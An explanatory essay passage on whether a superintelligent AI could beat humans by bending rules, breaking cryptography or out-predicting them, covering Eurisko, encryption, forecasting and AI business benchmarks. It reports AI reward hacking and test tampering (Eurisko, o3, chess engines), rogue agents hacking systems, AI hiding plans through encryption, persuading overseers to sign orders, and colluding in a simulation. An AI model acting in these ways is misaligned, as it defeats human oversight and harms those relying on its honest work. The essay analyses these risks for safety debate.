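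Lenat deserves part of the credit for Eurisko's win. He read its results about every 12 hours of running time, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited 60 percent of the win to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko, though he said neither could have won alone. The fleet that came second was similar but less extreme, so some human players had also been moving in the same direction.

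Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found unrealistic loopholes rather than principles of naval warfare. He thought its lack of common sense had helped, because most human designers followed rules that work in real life. The loopholes were in rules that people wrote, so the case is limited evidence about a contest with nature, whose laws nobody wrote. But people also write tax codes, contracts and computer programs, and those have loopholes too. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core software in October 2026.

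### How the organisers ended it

The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs during a battle, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft from that February, proposes many other changes. Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out, so the draft would limit ammunition. It would also give every shot some chance of hitting even the most elusive ship, and set time limits, since one game had lasted 550 rounds without a result. The draft doesn't mention Eurisko, and it lists tricks that many players were using, such as robot pilots to get around a limit on human ones.

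Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. Eurisko would have needed longer if it had started from nothing, but some of its general rules of thumb still applied, including one that the best choice is usually close to, but not at, an extreme. Most ships in its new fleet were very fast and had no armour. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had the year before, but Eurisko won again.

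The organisers then asked Lenat not to come back. He recalled them saying that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he "had no desire to see that happen," so he retired Eurisko undefeated.

A program run by a beginner had beaten the experts under two sets of rules, but its makers still had to stop when the organisers threatened to end the tournament. This threat resembles Schelling's commitment because the organisers were prepared to destroy something they valued. It worked because they could do without the tournament and Lenat didn't want to cause its end. A government that depended on an AI to run its hospitals or power grid could not so easily threaten to shut everything down.

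The organisers also knew about Lenat's strategy because he won in public. But someone who finds a tax loophole has good reason to keep quiet about it, and the authorities can't close it until they notice it.

### When a model breaks the rules

Eurisko also found a loophole in its own scoring. It scored the worth of each of its ideas, and Lenat noticed that one new rule's score kept rising. Johnson explains that the rule looked for the most valuable ideas and entered its own name as their creator, but did nothing useful.

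In tests in 2025, reasoning models that were supposed to beat a chess program sometimes tampered with it instead of outplaying it. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks (30 percent), but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks (0.7 percent). METR suggested that the rates differed partly because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Such rates depend heavily on the model and the task, so they don't show how often today's models would cheat in ordinary use.

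A referee who notices the tampering can disallow the win, and a software company that finds its AI has faked a test result can throw the result out. This kind of cheating works only when the scoring is automatic or nobody checks. Hacking into other systems is more serious, because disallowing a result does not undo a break-in. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents did this.

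### Cleverness or authority?

Skeptics can reply that changing the rules usually takes authority, allies or property more than cleverness. In Gwern's example, the owner can paint lines on the warehouse floor because it is his, but a robot with the same idea would need his permission. Nintendo could keep shops short of cartridges only because it controlled the supply. The Holland Sweetener Company survived Monsanto's price cuts partly because European authorities imposed duties on NutraSweet.

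Weaker parties can also change the rules. Holland had a tiny share of the market when it brought down the price, and workers with no say in running a company can stop it by going on strike. People outmatched by an AI could still use a commitment against it, such as building a data centre whose power goes off unless several officials in different places renew their approval each day, so that an AI couldn't keep the power on by persuading only one of them.

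At present, people also hold nearly everything needed to change the rules. They pass the laws, run the courts, and own the money and the computers that run AI. If the contest started today and each side kept what it has, people would have a much bigger advantage than a few extra pieces in chess.

But people can give authority away, and an AI might persuade them to do so. In an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), 900 people debated social and political questions online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 percent of the debates where the two differed. Without those details, it did about as well as a person. Shifting someone's opinion in a short debate is far easier than persuading a government to give up its powers, though an AI could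 also hold millions of conversations at once.

People may also hand authority to AI because it is profitable, even if the AI doesn't want power or outwit anyone. If a manager takes ten minutes to check each decision an AI makes, the firm can act on about 48 decisions in an eight-hour day. A rival that doesn't check can act on thousands. Unless the unchecked decisions are much worse, the cautious firm loses business. Firms that profit from AI can use the money to lobby for laws that let it do more. A state that came to rely more on taxes from AI companies and less on taxes from workers would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

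### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued in public about such a handover in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

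Mills also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

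Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by Mills's report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

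The four executives take similar public positions on the main point. None says that AI should govern, and all of their companies sell systems that make more and more decisions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the real danger is resignation. He told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who held this view. He didn't want AI to rule, but he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed.

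If that belief spreads, people might give up a strong position without a contest, much as Eurisko's opponents resigned after calculating their chances. Those opponents had the rules and both fleets in front of them, but nobody can do a similar calculation for the future of human government.

Amodei's reply depends on a distinction between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear for a single car but less clear for a series of tasks. A city council might let an AI time the traffic lights, then choose which roads to repair, then draft the transport budget. Each of these is a task, and the council still votes on the budget. But if the council has no staff left who could write a different budget, it can do little except approve the AI's draft. It could take the work back fairly easily in the first year, while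 the old planners were still there, but only with great difficulty ten years later.

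## Can the weaker side shelter behind hard problems?

People can hold on to the laws, money and computers they now control only if they can keep a cleverer rival out. Skeptics have a good argument that people can do this, because encryption gives the hard problem only to the attacker. The sender scrambles a message with a secret key, and a recipient who has the key unscrambles it in a fraction of a second. Anyone else must find the key or a flaw in the method. The reply that humans face the same limits assumes that both sides must solve the same hard problem, which is not the case with encryption.

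### A key against a faster machine

The most widely used version of the Advanced Encryption Standard is AES-128, according to Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026). Its key is 128 bits (binary digits) long, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the key's owner. The table shows how long it would take to try them all.

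| Key length | At a billion keys a second | On a machine a billion times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 2.3 years | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 38 million years | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 10²² years | 11 trillion years |
| 256 bits | 4 × 10⁶⁰ years | 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

On average, the attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys, which for a 128-bit key takes the faster machine about 390 times the age of the universe. A billion is roughly 2³⁰, so the owner can cancel the machine's advantage by adding 30 bits to the key. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256 adds 128 bits and takes only about 40 percent more work, because the cipher scrambles the data 14 times instead of 10.

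Exponential growth helps the weaker side here, because the weaker side chooses the size of the problem.

These figures hold only if the attacker has to try the keys one by one. The Allies didn't do that with Enigma, and nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't rule one out, because it would guarantee only that NP-hard problems have some hard instances, whereas a cipher must be hard to break for almost every key.

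The *one-time pad* doesn't depend on any such assumption. It combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. The scrambled text could stand for any message of that length, so no amount of computing can reveal which one was sent. But the sender and receiver must secretly share a new key for every message, which is too much trouble for most purposes.

Internet users also need to agree on keys with strangers over lines that anyone can tap. *Public-key* methods such as RSA make this possible by using problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. These problems have more mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. Mathematicians found shortcuts for attacking RSA long ago, so it needs keys of about 3,072 bits to match a 128-bit AES key.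 *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) argues that public-key encryption depends on shaky assumptions and that AI might break it.

### Barriers made of hard problems

In April 2026, Adams proposed that anyone serious about putting obstacles around AI should build them out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. He wrote that the results of complexity theory seem depressing as limits on human ambition but become encouraging as material for "boxes that no intelligence can escape." He admitted that he had not worked out how to turn cryptography into AI safety.

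Digital signatures come closest to what Adams has in mind. The holder of a secret key can sign an order, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the key. The control system of a dam could keep the gates shut unless three engineers had signed the order to open them. An AI that could outthink the engineers on everything else still couldn't forge their signatures. But it might persuade them to sign, or the dam's owner might give it a key so it could run the dam at night.

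Hard problems also protect AI from people. An AI could encrypt its plans, or its messages to its own copies, and investigators would have 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys to try. Encryption helps whoever has something to protect, and for now that is mostly people.

### Two devices and a wire

In their exchange with Gwern, lazygraduatestudent argued that people could keep a superintelligence from reading their messages. They accepted that computer security was "a terrible mess", but blamed how people had set up computers and the internet rather than the mathematics. They imagined two new devices, joined by a wire, that could only edit text and encrypt it with RSA. An AI would have to break RSA or get physical access to a device to read the messages.

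Gwern replied that encryption is of little use if attackers can bypass the mathematics. They can exploit faulty software, tamper with a device or target the people who use it. He pointed out that the US National Security Agency couldn't break a well-known email encryption program but could still break into its users' laptops.

To lazygraduatestudent, this only confirmed the point, since "if the AI needs physical access, it is not omnipotent," and defenders would know to prevent that access. Gwern compared this to knowing that the way to avoid losing money on Wall Street is to buy low and sell high.

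The risk of a break-in depends heavily on how many devices people have to guard. Suppose each device has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break-in during the year is then 0.2 percent for two devices and 99 percent for a company with 5,000 laptops. A few officials could probably protect a few secrets in the way lazygraduatestudent describes, but a bank or a hospital couldn't operate with only two text editors.

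An AI with no robots or human helpers still can't reach a device that isn't connected to anything. If it has to recruit someone, that person may report it.

### Has AI broken a cipher that people use?

AI's first notable success against a serious cryptographic design came in July 2026, against HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody was using. HAWK was meant to resist quantum computers, which could one day break RSA. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. For the smallest test version, this cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer.

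A larger version, HAWK-512, was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, by the cryptographer Aumasson (2026), reports that the new figure is at most 2¹⁰⁸ and might be as low as 2⁸¹. The attack still takes exponential time, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. Anthropic says that doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its security but remove many of the reasons for using it. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition for a US standard.

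Mythos made less progress against AES. It found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one on a simplified AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Live Science's *AI found a weakness* notes that the attack doesn't work on the full cipher. Aumasson thinks the more significant result may be that Mythos found nothing stronger.

*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes how, in August, AI agents found faults in eight published cryptographic schemes. All the faults were in how the designers had used the hard problem their scheme relied on, not in the problem itself. One voting system, for example, let voters prove how they had voted, which would let someone buy their votes. Gwern's point about going around the hard problem therefore applies within mathematics as well as to laptops and people.

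In November, Anthropic published an attack on the problems behind the new US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. It shows that longer keys add much less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. But at the key lengths people use, the attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts, calls the attack "galactic" in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and says that older attacks, though also hopeless, need far less computation.

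The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis didn't weaken any cipher in use, since the new method is slower than existing ones at any practical size. Fortnow says on the blog Computational Complexity that the result doesn't come close to giving similarly fast methods for all NP problems. RSA never depended on the hypothesis, because the best methods for breaking it already took less than exponential time.

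The details of the most serious discovery are still secret. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected methods or explain how to exploit the weaknesses, but said that the new quantum-resistant standards did not have them.

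AI has found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, though nobody has publicly shown it breaking a deployed cipher. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly says in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that systems are less secure than people expected but that "cracked" is the wrong word. Adams had written in April that serious people were mostly not worried about AI making cryptography obsolete. That still looks reasonable for AES, but too confident for public-key methods.

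### Changing the locks in time

A defender whose cipher proves weak can switch to another. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to switch, rather than faith in any single method, as the real measure of readiness. CIRG also recommends combining two methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker must break both. If each has a 1 in 20 chance of failing within ten years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 400. The true risk is probably higher, because an AI that can break one may also be good at breaking the other.

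Switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes time. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, but a presidential order from June gives US agencies until 2035. It also reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and new ciphers can't protect those copies.

In this case, the companies that found the weaknesses warned the government. A hostile AI that found one would have good reason to keep it secret and use it. But people can also use AI to test their ciphers before they depend on them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI is getting good at this at an ideal time, while the world is choosing new methods. In the best case, people would gain real confidence in the hard problems that survive the testing.

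### Faulty software

Most attackers look for programming errors instead of weak ciphers. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number they exploit roughly doubled along with the total, to about 1,400.

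The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. According to CyberScoop's account of 24 November, the centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it saw. This is evidence that ordinary defences work against today's attackers, many of whom use cheap models. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might find new kinds of attack or avoid being seen.

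AI that finds flaws also helps the people who fix them. A company can use it to search its own program before release, and once an error is fixed, attackers can no longer exploit it. But the company must get the fix to every customer, and each new version can introduce new errors.

### Checking is easier than finding

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, which gives people another advantage over a cleverer rival. It lets them use an AI's work without trusting the AI.

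The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had built with Claude over about 41 days. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that the version in Lean, the proof-checking language, has 17.4 million lines. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days, but Lean's maintainers certified it the day after its release. A small program at the core of Lean checks every step against fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on how clever or dishonest the proof's author is.

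Someone still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one people wanted, because a dishonest AI could prove a slightly different theorem from the one it described. Martin reports that only AI models had compared the formal statements with Anthropic's November papers on quantum-resistant encryption.

Many useful answers are also hard to check. A driver can check the length of a route by adding up its legs, but nobody can check a twenty-year plan to reform a country's schools so simply.

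### Software with a proof

Engineers can check software the same way, by writing down exactly what a program must do and then proving that the code does it for every possible input. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years.

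Engineers later used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter for a US military research programme. Professional hackers started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer but couldn't reach the flight controls.

Barak and Edelman suggest in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people with AI tools could verify far more software, and so keep hackers out of sensitive systems. The Riemann proof makes this more plausible. It is more than 80 times as long as the seL4 proof, and Alpöge and Claude built it in six weeks. Lines in the two proof languages aren't equivalent, and proving a theorem isn't the same as verifying an operating system, but the labour of writing proofs may no longer be the main obstacle.

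A proof that a program is correct covers only the requirements that were written down, and it depends on its assumptions being true. The proof for the seL4 kernel assumed that the processor worked correctly, but in 2018 researchers revealed flaws in most modern processors that could let one program read another's secrets. People may also forget to include a requirement, so a program can be provably correct and still unsafe.

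A proof that only authorised users can open a file does not protect the file from an AI that the owner has authorised. A company that wants an AI to do its accounts, for example, has to let it read them.

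## Does an unpredictable world cap the value of being smarter?

People may fail to plan decades ahead because nobody can predict the world that far, not because they lack computing power. If so, a superintelligence's plans for the 2040s might fail about as often as ours. A skeptic could give up every claim about NP-hard problems and encryption and still have this good argument, because it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP and a better algorithm wouldn't get around it.

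### Errors that double

In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences grow exponentially. The weather is the best-known example. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and that a superintelligence has data a thousand times more accurate than ours. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after 20 days its forecast is as far out as ours was at the start. Its useful forecasts therefore reach only about 20 days further than ours. In general, a forecast stays useful for

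d × log₂(E / e)

days, where d is the doubling time, e is the error at the start and E is the largest error that the user can tolerate. Data a million times better would add 40 days. Adding a year would take data about 10⁵⁵ times better.

Even 20 days is probably an overestimate for real weather. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, double much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger patterns around them. Each improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain would never exceed two days. Lorenz calculated a limit of two to three weeks for forecasting day-to-day weather.

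### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) makes the same argument with a simplified pinball table, flat and frictionless, with three round disks arranged in a triangle. The ball moves by simple geometry, but each time it hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so thinking harder can't extend the prediction.

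Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this to a superintelligence with unlimited computing power but bound by the laws of physics. They question the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability in virtually every field. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that falling short of omniscience doesn't mean having little headroom.

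The pinball example supports the commenter's point. A person who could locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, compared with 12 for a perfect predictor. The perfect predictor would have a huge advantage in a game that depended on the eighth bounce, but none if it depended on the twentieth.

### Are long plans a poor use of intelligence?

Barak and Edelman extend the argument from physics to companies and countries. They sketch a curve of how much skill it takes to predict events as well as anyone can. At first, the skill required rises as forecasts reach further ahead. Eventually events become so unpredictable that a simple rule does as well as the most sophisticated method. For instance, a meteorologist needs a powerful computer to forecast next week's temperature, but for a day next year, the average for that date is about as good as anything.

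They conclude that AI will have its largest advantage at a middle range. An AI engineer might far outperform a human one, but an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any, over a human chief executive. They support this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Test score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
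|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

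That inference is weak, because employers choose leaders for many traits at once. Suppose a board gives equal weight to twelve unrelated traits, including intelligence, stamina and charm, and picks people who are three standard deviations above average on the total. They will average only about 0.87 standard deviations above the mean on each trait (3/√12). The large-firm executives' score is almost exactly the same, even though intelligence counts as much as any other trait in this example. Medical schools, by contrast, select heavily on exam results, which correlate with test scores.

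The executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm, which is not what one would expect if intelligence mattered less in jobs with longer horizons and more people to manage. A commenter on the essay disputes its division of jobs, noting that mathematicians can follow a research programme for decades while many companies concentrate on the next quarter.

The data also cover only the human range, so they don't show how much intelligence far beyond that range would help. Similarly, a study might find that the fastest-running postmen deliver hardly any more letters than the rest, but it wouldn't measure how much a van would help.

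Barak and Edelman give another reason to doubt that AI will be good at long plans. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the system reaches the reward in 37 percent of hundred-step attempts but only 0.004 percent of thousand-step ones. A company can't go back to an earlier position and try again, as a chess program can. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding progress along the way, if they can tell what counts as progress.

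### Can AI predict events better than the best people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that much of the error in forecasting events such as elections is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit. They therefore predict that AI will never do meaningfully better than trained human forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he has never found a decisive refutation and calls forecasting a great test case.

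Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. In spring 2026, both teams answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | AI team's average score per question |
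|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the spring result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the AI team may really have been slightly better or somewhat worse. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) describes the summer gap as too small to confirm that the professionals were ahead. When Metaculus ranked people and programs individually, professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the first four.

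ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events.

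The human scores on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that the superforecasters never saw. According to *The copier line*, their baseline includes 521 questions generated from data series and only 57 from prediction markets, but the two sets count equally. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with a snapshot of human performance. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* discusses the April standings and gives an average squared error on market questions of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. The company has an interest in the answer, but its complaint about the old baseline is fair. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn.

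The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. He thinks judgment matters less than he had believed, because people often use it to replace analysis they don't have time to do. AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.)

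AI now forecasts about as well as the best humans on questions that events settle within months. We would expect this if both had reached a ceiling, but also if AI were on its way to surpassing people. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that social events can be predicted only up to a limit, but says nobody knows where that limit is. The change between spring and summer was too small to show whether AI was still gaining. Alexander expected another year of results to give a good idea of whether it was, and two years to be decisive.

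Even when two sides forecast equally well, one can have a large advantage if its forecasts are much faster and cheaper. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that colds in the US would halve by 2040. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money.

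None of these results tests the skeptics' claim about predictions decades ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that accuracy on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. No forecaster, human or machine, has a long record of detailed twenty-year predictions.

Weather forecasting offers some evidence that expert methods aren't always close to the limit. Meteorologists spent decades improving models based on the physics of the atmosphere. *Save 2050* (2026) reports that machine-learning models now beat these physical models at medium-range global forecasts, at negligible running cost. In December 2024, Google DeepMind published GenCast, which learned from about 40 years of past weather. It outperformed the leading European physical model on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures, in forecasts of up to 15 days.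 But this lead lies within the range that Lorenz thought predictable, as Barak and Edelman's curve would suggest, and GenCast can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year.

### AI in charge of a business

Running a company requires more than forecasting. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 AI models three attempts each at running a simulated software company for 500 days. Every company started with $1 million and no customers. The models set prices, bought advertising and funded research while competitors improved and customers' tastes changed. They had to infer customer satisfaction from sales, cancellations and social media.

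Only three models finished any run with more than $1 million. Claude Fable 5 did best with $12.6 million, though one of its three companies went bankrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two. A rule-based program with no language model finished with $15.8 million.

Chen and colleagues chose the program's settings by testing many combinations in the simulator, an opportunity the models didn't have, so its result supports Barak and Edelman's expectation that simple rules do well at long horizons less than it appears to. They also estimate, loosely, that $2.2 billion was achievable, about 170 times the best model's result. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested made money, so unpredictability over a long horizon can't be the main reason for the poor results.

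Real businesses have been even harder for AI to run. The company Andon Labs gave Mona, an AI based on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm from April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May Mona had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot old orders when they dropped out of its limited working memory. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded the takings.

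Newer models did no better over a few days. On 30 November, Andon Labs let Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and about $2,700 in losses. Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and sold nothing. But few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours, so this test can't show how the businesses would have done over a year.

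AI has done much better in a simpler simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Its score is the average final balance from five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000. In a later version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

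Barak and Edelman are right so far that AI is better at engineering than at running a company. But Mona's problem with the gloves came from poor memory, not chaos. Developers may be able to fix that, whereas a real limit on prediction would remain however good the models became.

### Correcting mistakes faster

Unpredictability affects both sides of a contest, so the side that reacts faster may win even if neither can see far ahead. If errors double every two days, someone who measures daily can correct an error after it has grown by a factor of 1.4, while someone who measures every 20 days lets it grow by a factor of about 1,000. An AI that revised its plans every hour could have a similar advantage over a government that revised its plans once a year.

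The best runs in CEO-Bench fit this idea. Claude Fable 5 kept changing its strategy until late in the simulation and finished with $12.6 million. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, became passive once it had built up some cash, and finished with $2.4 million. But two runs are weak evidence, and the models differed in other ways.

Correcting mistakes quickly requires quick feedback and decisions that can be undone. A government that changes how schools teach reading will wait years for the full results, however fast its advisers think, and a country can't undo a missile strike. Reacting quickly can even do harm when most changes are random, as when a café halves its bread order after every slow morning and keeps running out of sandwiches.

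### Controlling what nobody can predict

John von Neumann reportedly said that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Nobody can predict which way a broom standing on its handle will fall, but a person can keep it upright with small hand movements. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that the same approach can work on chaotic systems. Because small pushes have large effects in these systems, tiny adjustments at the right moments can hold them close to a regular pattern.

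Avoiding chaos is often simpler than predicting it. A farmer with a greenhouse doesn't need to know when it will hail. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* says that control usually works this way, and that only a fool gets into situations where he must perform like a genius. The commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay similarly expects a capable AI to choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. For example, a government that can close the roads and cut off the telephones doesn't have to predict who will start a revolt in order to prevent it.

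Control has its own requirements. The person balancing the broom has to watch it constantly and move faster than it falls. Von Neumann hoped to control the weather, but the atmosphere is too large for anyone to measure and push in enough places. Steering a storm ten days away would also require forecasting where it would go with and without the push, so controlling events far in advance still depends on predicting them. In a market or a war, other people are also trying to influence the outcome. Closing the roads takes police officers or soldiers, whom an AI would first have to win over or replace.

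### Winning without a long plan

Modern humans probably had no plan to replace the Neanderthals, and natural selection produced eyes and wings without foresight. An AI that did slightly better work than its rivals each week could also be far ahead after ten years without ever planning beyond the next week, provided its gains compounded. If so, Barak and Edelman's claim that AI will be strongest at short-range work is less reassuring than it sounds.

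But a series of good short-term choices can lead to a bad outcome. A chess program that always takes the most valuable piece on offer will soon fall into a trap, and a firm that cuts maintenance every quarter will raise its profits until its machines break down. Avoiding such mistakes requires planning ahead, though perhaps not very far.

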